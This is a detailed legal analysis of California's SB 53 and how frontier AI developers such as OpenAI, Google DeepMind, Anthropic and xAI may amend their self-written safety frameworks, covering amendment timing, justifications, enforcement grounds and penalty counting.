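# Self-Amendable AI Safety Frameworks and the Problem of Enforcing Them

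## What do publish-and-follow safety laws require?

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer of the most powerful AI models sets out its technical and organisational protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk from those models. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This is a publish-and-follow law because the developer writes its own framework and the state can penalise the developer for not following it. New York, Illinois and the European Union have taken related approaches.

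### What a framework contains

A framework works through conditional commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say they would like frameworks to require a safeguard of stated strength if a measurable sign of danger reaches a stated level. A developer that cannot achieve that safeguard would have to pause development or deployment until it can.

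*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In early 2025, Anthropic's policy required a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. In May 2025, the company had not shown that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, but it added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

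Other companies make similar promises in vaguer terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, has a tier for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds mitigations that reduce the risk enough. Whether a model has reached a tier depends partly on "holistic judgment". An outsider checking whether OpenAI had kept this promise would first have to work out what the company counts as acceptable.

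### From voluntary policies to statute

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023, and 11 others have followed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described how the government had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted that November. It also recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific mitigations at each. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework that December, calling it "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme,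 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments allowed that the companies' approaches "may evolve", in which case the companies would publicly explain the change and their reasons. California later enacted a rule on amendments that closely resembles this provision. Nobody could enforce the Seoul commitments, and in late 2025 *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index maintained by the AI evaluation group METR, still listed six signatories without a published framework.

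California's first attempt at legislation, SB 1047, was much more demanding. State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, set up a state board to issue guidance and required developers to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that any effective framework had to keep pace with the technology. He then commissioned a group of academics to advise him, and they delivered the California Report in June 2025. Wiener's second bill was much narrower, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) state that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them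 reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law adopted the companies' own practice, including their ability to revise their frameworks, and added a penalty.

### Whom SB 53 covers and what it demands

Only large frontier developers must write a framework, and they are defined by two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that in October 2025 outside analysts put only a few models above the computing threshold, including recent ones from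 OpenAI and xAI, with other major laboratories likely to cross it soon. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the revenue test because a small company can also build a dangerous model, and they could quote the California Report in support.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

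A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish on its website a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations in the light of those assessments
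4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of mitigations
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against tampering and unauthorised transfer
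8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that it actually carries these processes out
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report contains basic facts such as intended uses, supported languages and a way to get in touch. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. The company may include this information in the system card it would probably have published anyway, and it may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details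 if it describes and justifies the redactions. The report matters to enforcers because the company must record in it what it did under its own rules for each model. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

### Ten headings and no minimum

The ten matters are headings, and legislators did not set a minimum commitment under any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the last committee hearing on the bill, says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards"; developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Under the fifth heading, for example, a developer could write that it will have an outside laboratory test every model for weapons risk before release,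 which would create a duty that a court could apply. It could also seem to address the heading by writing that it will consult third parties where it thinks this useful, which would create hardly any duty.

A developer's published framework must cover all ten headings to comply, and a text with no protocols at all would presumably fall outside the statutory definition of a framework. Beyond these minimum requirements, the legal duty differs from company to company, and the company that makes the most precise commitments is the most exposed to a penalty.

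In a study at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores rate written text against a demanding ideal, so they are weak evidence of how safely a company behaves. But the reasons for the low scores matter for enforcement. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for weighty actions such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also say it is legally unclear what would count as violating such a document under SB 53.

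Only the Attorney General can sue under these provisions; competitors, customers and injured members of the public cannot. No agency reviews a framework before the developer adopts it. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report a safety incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement that the law prohibits. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with just enough revenue to count as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The business groups still considered the maximum too high, complaining that a "possible paperwork error" could cost a company $1 million,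 and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

### Why legislators let developers write the rules

Part of the explanation is political, since Newsom had already vetoed the stricter design. But there was also a reasoned case for leaving the content to companies. The California Report sets out much of it, though it takes no position on any particular bill.

One argument for these laws is that AI companies know the most about what their models can do and how they might fail, so a good policy should draw on that expertise. Another is that the evidence changes quickly. Bommasani and colleagues noted that evidence of models' contribution to weapons risks had grown even between their draft in March 2025 and their final text in June. A statute that fixed the right test for biological risk in one year could easily require the wrong one in the next. The companies' own documents lend this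 some support. OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control over a model as exploratory and liable to change substantially, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. But companies would also rewrite their policies often if they were dropping inconvenient promises, and the number of versions doesn't show which explanation is right.

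The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends a "trust but verify" approach, with the emphasis on verification. It cites tobacco manufacturers, which publicly stressed uncertainty about the harms of smoking after their own research had confirmed them. It also cites ExxonMobil, which called global warming projections speculative even though its own researchers had modelled warming with considerable accuracy. The report concludes from such cases that disclosure is insufficient by itself and that outsiders with no commercial ties to a developer must be able to check the developer's claims. It also calls on policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies disclose.

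SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits of large developers from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before passage. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, concluded that catching a company in breach of its own policies would now depend almost entirely on an insider choosing to speak up. SB 53 protects such insiders only if they are employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, because the late amendments also removed contractors. Anthropic viewed the bill more favourably. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the company argued that disclosure requirements put "trust but verify" into practice, and do so better than the technical mandates of SB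 1047. That is a fair description of disclosure when outsiders can test the disclosed facts, but they usually can't test whether a company followed its internal procedure for approving a model.

Audits would have shown only whether a developer complied with its framework as it stood. Under SB 53, the framework that the Attorney General enforces is self-amendable, meaning the developer may change it without anyone else's consent as long as it publishes any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The wording is careful, because a company can still abandon a commitment openly. If a developer finds that its next model would cross a published threshold before the promised safeguards are ready, it can hold the model back, or it can rewrite the threshold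 and release the model in compliance with the new text.

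## How can a developer lawfully change its own framework?

SB 53's rules on changing a framework consist of a few sentences in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. They apply equally whether a change makes the framework stricter or weaker.

### What the clauses require

Paragraph (a)(6), one of the ten headings every framework must cover, requires the developer to describe how it approaches "revisiting and updating" the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The word "any" suggests that a developer need not set fixed triggers. But because the change procedure is part of the framework, the developer must comply with it. A company that writes that its board must approve every amendment has a legal duty to get that approval, but it has hardly any duty if it writes only that it will revise the document from time to time.

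Under paragraph (b)(1), a developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. Only the review is compulsory, so a developer that reviews its framework and decides to change nothing has complied. It does not have to publish the result, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the review took place. Some lawyers' summaries leave out "as appropriate". The law firm Davis Polk writes that frameworks "must be updated annually", and Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) likewise describes a duty to review and update.

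Under paragraph (b)(2), the amendment clause, a developer that makes a material modification must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. It has to publish the whole new text, but it doesn't have to mark the changes, give the date it adopted them or keep the old version online. Readers may therefore need a saved copy of the old version to see what changed. The developer probably doesn't have to announce the change either, since a text can be conspicuous on a website without a press release. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, Google DeepMind issued no press release for its April 2026 update, although it had issued one for every earlier version.

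The clause applies only to the framework that a developer keeps to comply with SB 53. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use a new document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for this and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, but a change to that policy alone presumably does not trigger the 30-day deadline.

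Immaterial changes have no publication deadline. The general duty to publish the framework presumably covers them, because otherwise the website would show a version the developer no longer followed. But a developer that considers a change immaterial does not have to explain it.

Under subdivision (f), a developer may redact an amended framework and its justification on the same terms as a transparency report. The developer must describe and justify the redactions only as far as the concern behind them permits. If a company rewrote its rules for protecting model weights and redacted the new standard, readers would learn that the standard had changed but might not learn whether it was now stricter or weaker. The company must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the Attorney General could in principle obtain it later. SB 53 does not similarly require developers to keep old versions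 of frameworks they published in full.

### What legislators left out

Several controls that one might expect in an amendment clause are missing from SB 53:

- a definition of "material"
- a standard that the justification has to meet
- advance notice of a change, to the public or to the state
- an agency that reviews the change, before or after it takes effect
- a bar on lowering the level of protection

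The lack of a definition of "material" matters most in practice, because the duties to publish within 30 days and to give reasons both depend on it. The word appears throughout the statute, in phrases such as "material risk" and "materially false". The statute also uses "material modifications" for changes to a model after its original training run, again without defining it. Developers must describe in the framework how they decide that they have modified a model enough to owe a new transparency report, but they don't have to describe how they decide that a change to the framework itself is material.

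A sensible test of whether an edit is material would look at how it changes the developer's duties. Changing "will" to "may" in a promise to commission outside tests removes the promise, while adding a long glossary may leave those duties unchanged, unless it redefines a term such as "acceptable risk". The answer is less clear if a developer replaces one test for biological risk with a newer one that it considers equivalent and its critics consider easier to pass. It is also less clear if the developer makes six small edits in a year, none of them important alone, which together raise the level of danger at which safeguards apply. In each case the developer decides first whether the change is material. The Attorney General can contest that decision in court, but only if someone notices the edit.

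No California agency is assigned to fill the gap. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to definitions every year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations, but only to designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of California's. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary of a federal bill, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would have 180 days to set criteria for material changes to frameworks, after public notice and comment.

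The content of the justification is just as open. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises that a developer must post a "brief justification". The word "brief" is the firm's, though a short statement would probably be enough. The developer doesn't have to admit that the new text protects the public less, cite evidence, or explain why a smaller change would not have been enough. "Our competitors have released similar models without this safeguard" is a justification in the ordinary sense, and it could well be the real reason. A list of edits without reasons probably isn't a justification. If the stated reason is untrue, the developer may also violate SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements.

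A lawyer for the state could make two arguments that the law implicitly bars a developer from weakening its framework, but neither argument looks strong. The first is that the annual review clause calls for updates "as appropriate", and a less protective update is not appropriate. That phrase, however, qualifies the duty to update after a review and does not restrict changes at other times. The second relies on the legislative finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A finding creates no duty of its own, and this one also describes the Legislature's intent as creating "more transparency", which a developer provides even when it openly publishes a weaker text. In its summary of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the amendment clause almost word for word and mentioned no limit on the direction of a change.

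### A release inside the 30-day window

The absence of advance notice creates a timing problem. Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for weapons risk before release. On 1 March, the company's leadership adopts a new text that allows its own staff to do the testing. On 10 March, it releases a model that only its own staff have tested. On 31 March, the thirtieth day after adoption, it publishes the new text with a justification.

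The developer has published on time. Whether it broke its framework on 10 March depends on which version was in force that day, and SB 53 has no rule on when an amendment takes effect.

| Date | Event | Text on the website | Text in force if adoption counts | Text in force if publication counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Developer adopts the weaker text | Old | New | Old |
| 10 March | Developer releases the model | Old | New, so the release complies | Old, so the release is a breach |
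| 31 March | Developer publishes the weaker text | New | New | New |

If a change takes effect when the developer adopts it, the developer then has 30 days to tell the public. For three weeks after the release, anyone who checked the website would have found a promise of outside testing that no longer bound the company. The developer could even have adopted the new text on 9 March, released the model the next day and published the text on 8 April.

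The wording gives a good deal of support to the reading that a change takes effect before it is published. Under paragraph (b)(2), a developer "makes" a modification and then publishes the "modified" framework, so the modification seems to be complete before anyone outside has seen it. A frontier AI framework is defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, with no requirement that they be published. The penalty clause covers a developer that fails to comply with "its own" framework, where legislators could have written "its published framework". The 30-day allowance makes most sense if the new text already applies during those 30 days.

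The case for counting from publication starts with subdivision (a), which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish "a frontier AI framework". The four verbs share one object, which suggests that the company has to obey the same document that the public can read. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and its findings include a need for "timely and accurate information". A rule that lets a company drop a safeguard the day before a release and disclose this a month later serves that purpose badly. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) write that a developer must follow its "announced" security practices. They use the word in passing in a summary and don't argue about versions, but most people would probably understand the duty that way.

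Counting from publication would also place little burden on developers, because a company that urgently needs a new rule can publish it on the day it adopts it. The 30 days would still be the longest time that an adopted text may stay unpublished. A developer would have to publish first only if it wanted to rely on a weaker text. It could follow a stricter one straight away, because doing so would normally satisfy the old text as well.

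On balance, the law's wording favours adoption, though not overwhelmingly, and its purposes favour publication. A court would have to decide whether the instruction to construe the law liberally can outweigh the order of events in paragraph (b)(2). The developer would presumably reply that a company shouldn't be penalised for using a period that the Legislature gave it.

If the court chose adoption, it would then have to decide when a modification is "made". That could be, for example, when an executive signs it, when the board votes for it, or when staff start working to the new rule. An oral decision should not be enough, because the definition requires *documented* protocols. A developer could settle the matter by stating in its own change procedure which step brings an amendment into effect. Otherwise the date depends on the company's internal records, and a developer that skipped a test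 on 10 March would have a reason to claim that it had dropped the requirement on the 9th.

If the developer in the example did not publish until 5 April, it would have missed the deadline. If the amendment takes effect on adoption, that is probably the only violation, because the new text already applied on 10 March. If it takes effect on publication, the release is a second violation. A court could also hold that the amendment is valid only if published on time, in which case the old text would apply for the whole period, but paragraph (b)(2) mentions no such condition.

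Even if adoption counts, this developer would struggle to hide its change until 31 March. The transparency report due by release day has to cover the role of outside evaluators, and an honest one would reveal that no outside laboratory had tested the model. A careful reader could compare the report with the framework on the website and see the mismatch on 10 March, three weeks before the company had to explain it. The report would expose this change because the abandoned promise concerned outside testing. It might not reveal a reduction in the number of people who must approve access to the company's model weights.

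### How OpenAI amends its framework

Section 7 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out the procedure for changing the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses whether planned releases are safe, can start a change. So can the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel or "executive leadership". The legal department oversees the process "in collaboration with relevant internal stakeholders" and determines which updates the framework needs.

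OpenAI then presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI Ireland is the subsidiary responsible for following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Within 30 days of the update, OpenAI publishes a changelog that lists and justifies the changes. This is slightly more than California requires, since readers don't have to compare two versions to find what changed.

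This part is headed "Update and approval process", but it does not say who approves updates. Presenting an update to a committee "for oversight" is different from asking for its consent, and OpenAI doesn't commit to presenting it before the update takes effect. The committee may well have the power to block a change under OpenAI's other governance rules. If so, OpenAI has left that power out of the section on amendments, where SB 53 would have made it an enforceable commitment.

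The lawyers' role is also larger than the safety staff's. The legal department decides which updates are necessary and chooses the factors for the yearly assessment. Since OpenAI does not define a "material" update either, the department presumably also decides which changes go to the boards. The Safety Advisory Group can propose changes, but the procedure does not require its agreement to changes that executives propose. Lawyers normally manage compliance documents, but they are also the people in a company most likely to notice, and want to remove, a commitment the company might break.

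OpenAI's assessment takes place at least every 12 months. Reasons for an update include changes in the law, model capabilities, available safeguards and industry standards, as well as incidents elsewhere in the industry. If OpenAI finds that it has not adhered to the EU code, it will draw up and carry out a remediation plan and update the framework "as appropriate". So when its conduct differs from the framework, OpenAI may change either or both. It also promises to keep the framework up to date with its "policies and procedures", which suggests that internal practice will often change before the published document does.

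Under these procedures, OpenAI would fail to comply with its own framework if it made a material update and never presented it to the Safety and Security Committee, even if the update was an improvement. An enforcer would find it harder to challenge a late presentation, because OpenAI has set no deadline for it. OpenAI could also use the same procedure to remove the committee's role altogether. Because it counts the 30 days from "the update", OpenAI seems to assume that it will make a change before publishing it. A company's drafting doesn't decide what a statute means, but OpenAI has not promised to wait for publication before it relies on a new text.

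### Google DeepMind and xAI

As far as the GovAI staff member could tell, Google DeepMind has no separate compliance document for SB 53, so its *Frontier Safety Framework* presumably serves that purpose. Under version 3.1 (2026), the company reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Each review checks whether the framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the assessment and the updated version.

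Google DeepMind's procedure goes further than OpenAI's in one respect, because its internal review is not limited to material updates. But Google DeepMind doesn't name the reviewing bodies, which makes it difficult to show that the wrong people reviewed a change, and here too "review" need not mean approval. The GovAI staff member has a similar complaint about the framework's governance section, which does not identify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. In the section on updates, the company does not promise to publish changes within 30 days or to justify them, but if this is its SB 53 framework, the statute requires it to do both anyway.

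Google DeepMind comes closer than OpenAI to limiting the purpose of a change. It may update its testing and safeguards "where needed to ensure risk remains adequately assessed and addressed". A change made only to keep up with a competitor would not obviously fit that description. But the sentence continues "according to our current understanding", so the company could defend a weaker safeguard by saying it now considers the risk smaller.

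Its list of past changes shows how thin a justification can be. Most entries for version 3.1 record an edit, such as a new glossary or the merging of two risk categories, without giving a reason. An entry on stronger security does give a purpose, protection against insiders and non-state attackers. Few people will demand a longer explanation for tighter security, but an equally short entry for a weakened safeguard might not count as a justification.

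xAI's framework used looser language when SB 53 took effect. The version dated 30 December (xAI, 2025) opens with a plan to "continuously review and adjust" the document as "AI model development, capability and use cases evolve". These change constantly, so the plan would allow an update at almost any time. The sentence also doesn't require xAI to take any step before amending the text, so the Attorney General could not accuse xAI of violating it by skipping one. A newer version is dated 30 June (xAI, 2026).

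## Can California punish a developer for weakening its commitments?

Weakening a framework does not in itself violate SB 53. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish it properly or misleads people about it. A case against a developer that has weakened its commitments therefore has to rest on how it made or explained the change, or on what it did beforehand.

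### The grounds of liability

The most important ground for a penalty under section 22757.15 is a large developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". This ground doesn't require intent, so a developer whose staff forgot a promised test has violated the law, just like one that skipped the test deliberately, although the penalty for forgetting would presumably be smaller. A promise in a blog post or a separate voluntary policy counts only if the framework incorporates it.

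A developer is also liable if it fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document" that SB 53 requires. Because the document must be "compliant", a framework that omits one of the ten required headings would fall short, as would an amended framework without a justification. But this ground covers only duties to publish or send documents, not the duties to review the framework yearly and to keep redacted passages for five years. The law firm Steptoe lists failing to "update" a framework as a potential violation. That seems too broad, because a developer has to update only "as appropriate" and the penalty clause does not mention missed reviews. The Attorney General would have a better case if the developer's own framework promised a yearly review, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's do.

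The ban on materially false or misleading statements has two parts. The first covers statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. The second applies only to large developers and covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The second part is probably easier to enforce. If a company falsely writes that it ran every test its framework requires, the Attorney General only has to compare the statement with the framework and the test records. A false claim about the security of a test environment, for example, might fall outside the ban if it had no clear connection to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

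The remaining ground, failing to report a critical safety incident, has little to do with changes to a framework.

Under section 22757.15, the Attorney General can obtain only a civil penalty. SB 53 allows courts to issue injunctions when employees sue over retaliation, but it has no such provision for the Attorney General's cases. A developer could therefore pay a penalty for the way it deleted a commitment without having to restore it. The Attorney General can still use other laws, because SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies.

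### The good-faith exception

SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this exception was one of several amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

A developer has to satisfy both conditions. Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and outside researchers later show that it can. If competent staff ran sensible tests and believed the results, the exception protects the company. If the executive who made the announcement sincerely believed it but never asked to see test results, the statement was in good faith but probably not reasonable. If the safety team had already told the executive that the model failed the tests, the statement meets neither condition.

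SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith, although it sets detailed burdens of proof for retaliation cases. A party that relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies, which would put the burden on the developer. Who bears the burden could decide close cases, because most of the evidence about what a company's staff knew will be in the company's files.

The exception applies only to statements. A developer might honestly and reasonably misread its own rule on outside testing, release a model without the test and report that it followed its framework. The exception would excuse the inaccurate report but not the missing test, because good faith is no defence to failing to comply with a framework or failing to publish a change.

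### Six ways to weaken a commitment

The table applies these grounds to six situations. In each one, a large developer ends up doing less than its framework originally promised.

| What the developer does | Possible violation | What the Attorney General must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a weaker text on time and gives its true reason | None, unless it broke its own amendment procedure | A skipped step in that procedure | No violation |
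| Publishes a weaker text on time and gives a false reason | Misleading statement | The real reason, and that the developer knew it | Penalty for the false reason, but the weaker text stands |
| Publishes a weaker text late or never | Failure to publish, and perhaps breach of the old text | That the change was material, and when the developer made it | Strong case if someone discovers the change |
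| Makes a significant change but treats it as immaterial | Failure to publish a justification | That the change was material | Uncertain |
| Breaks its framework, then amends it to allow the same conduct | Breach of the old text | Which text was in force at the time | Violation for the earlier conduct only |
| Leaves the text alone but does less than it requires | Breach, and often a misleading statement | What the text required and what the developer did | Strong case if the promise was precise |

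Suppose a developer has promised that an outside laboratory will test every new model for weapons risk. It then publishes a new framework that assigns the testing to its own staff, and truthfully explains that the outside tests took six weeks and that its competitors do not wait for outside tests. The Attorney General could compare the two versions and show that the public now has less protection, but weakening a commitment in this way is not a ground for a penalty.

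The Attorney General could look for a procedural mistake. Committee papers would show, for example, whether OpenAI had presented a material update to its Safety and Security Committee, as its framework requires. He could also check what the company was still telling people elsewhere. If its sales material described outside testing a month after the company had stopped it, that description would be false. The original promise is harder to challenge, because a promise the company meant to keep doesn't become a false statement when the company drops it. He would need evidence that the company never intended to keep it.

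**A false reason.** Suppose the developer writes that outside testing added no useful information, when its leaders dropped the testing to meet a launch date. The Attorney General would first have to show that this justification is a statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. It probably is, since a framework is by definition a set of protocols for managing that risk. The developer might reply that its motives for dropping the testing are a separate subject.

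Proving the real reason would be harder. Useful evidence would include drafts of the justification, board papers, objections from safety staff and messages about the launch date. The state may not be able to see all of it, because a company can generally withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and at OpenAI the legal department oversees amendments. Companies also often have several reasons for a decision. If the leaders sincerely doubted that the tests were useful but also wanted to launch sooner, the Attorney General would have to argue that giving only one reason misled the public.

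California's case would be strongest if the developer had justified the change with a factual claim that investigators can check. For example, "Our last four outside tests found nothing new" is false if one of the four found a serious problem. A careful lawyer will prefer a statement like "Our understanding of testing has evolved", which is almost impossible to disprove. SB 53 sets no standard for a justification, so the vaguer statement may well satisfy the law.

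**A late or missing publication.** The Attorney General has to show that the developer made a material modification and did not publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. He does not need to prove a motive. Dated drafts, approval records and new instructions to staff could show when the developer made the change, and saved copies of its website could show when it published the new text.

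A developer that changed its framework without publishing the change may argue that the unpublished text was already in force, so its conduct complied. But it would then be admitting that it adopted a new text and failed to publish it. If it argues instead that the new text never took effect, then the published text still applied and the developer broke it. Once the 30 days have passed, the Attorney General can plead both versions and should be able to establish at least one violation, though he first has to learn that the unpublished text exists.

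A developer might replace "will" with "may" in its promise to commission outside tests, post the new text without giving a reason, and claim that the change is immaterial. Anyone with a copy of the old framework could find the edit. The dispute would be over whether the edit was "material", a term SB 53 does not define. The developer's sincere belief that the edit was minor would not be a defence.

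Internal records could still help show whether the edit was material. An email that reads "once this edit is live we can cancel the laboratory" would be strong evidence that it was. The case would be weaker if staff kept testing exactly as before. If the developer had described the new version as containing "clarifications only", the Attorney General could also challenge that description as misleading, though the good-faith exception would apply to it.

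Suppose that on 10 March the developer releases a model without the promised outside test, and on 20 March it adopts and publishes a new text that drops the promise, with a justification. The amendment should not cure the earlier breach. SB 53 has no provision that lets developers cure violations after the fact, although business groups had asked for one. And if a developer could rewrite the rule after breaking it, it could escape almost any penalty.

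The penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own" framework. The present tense gives the developer only a weak argument that it escapes the penalty because it complies now. The duty would mean very little if it applied only to whatever text existed on the day of the lawsuit. Attorney General Rob Bonta took a similar view in February 2026, in a case that did not involve SB 53. Elon Musk's xAI had added measures against sexualised images of real people, but Bonta said that stopping "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did", as The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported.

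The amendment would still help the developer avoid further violations, because from 20 March it could release other models without outside tests. If the developer claimed to have adopted the new text before the release, investigators would want meeting minutes and the document's editing history. If it called the amendment a clarification, a court would have to decide whether the old words could mean what the developer now said they meant.

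The penalty clause applies most directly when a developer breaks a commitment that its framework still contains. If the developer has promised an outside test before every release, the Attorney General must show that it released a model without one. The developer's transparency report might prove this. For a promise about internal conduct, such as having two executives approve every copy of a model's weights, the Attorney General would probably need access logs or a witness.

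The case becomes much harder if the framework promises outside tests only "where appropriate". The Attorney General could try to show that nobody at the company considered whether a test was appropriate, which would mean the company had failed to follow even this vague procedure. The lack of any record would support that claim. If somebody considered a test and decided against it, the Attorney General would have to challenge their judgment.

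It is also unclear how a court would read an ambiguous commitment. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a framework is not a contract, and courts can be reluctant to impose penalties under unclear rules. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally may not extend to a company's framework. The law firm ZwillGen, in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), advises large developers to ensure "rigorous compliance" with their frameworks, and one way for a developer to do that is to promise less.

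### How many violations, and how much money?

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not define a violation. Suppose a developer has promised to get an outside test and the approval of two executives before every release. It releases three models without doing either, and sells all three for 30 days before anyone notices. The maximum then depends heavily on whether a court counts models, broken promises, or days.

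Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty | Time for Anthropic to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole course of conduct | 1 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Each broken commitment | 2 | $2 million | 16 minutes |
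| Each model | 3 | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Each commitment for each model | 6 | $6 million | 47 minutes |
| Each commitment for each model on each day | 180 | $180 million | 23 hours |

There is a fairly good case for counting each model as a separate violation. The developer had to test every model it released and publish a transparency report for each one, so it made a new decision to break its framework each time. Counting each broken commitment separately is also plausible, though the developer would reply that the penalty clause refers to failing to comply with a framework, which is one document no matter how many commitments it contains.

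The case for daily counting looks weaker, because legislators who want a penalty for each day of a violation usually write that into the law, and SB 53 doesn't include it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on the "severity and duration" of a violation, but the statute mentions only severity. A court could treat a longer violation as more severe, but the penalty still couldn't exceed the $1 million limit. Daily counting makes more sense for a continuous promise, such as keeping model weights in a secure environment, than for a test that the developer should have run once before release.

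When a developer fails to publish an amendment, it is natural to count one violation per amendment. A developer that secretly removes five commitments in one new version has failed to publish one document, and could argue that it owes at most $1 million. The Attorney General could seek a larger penalty by showing that each later release broke the old text, if a court agreed that the old text was still in force. If the developer repeated a false claim in a system card, a blog post and a letter, that might count as three violations.

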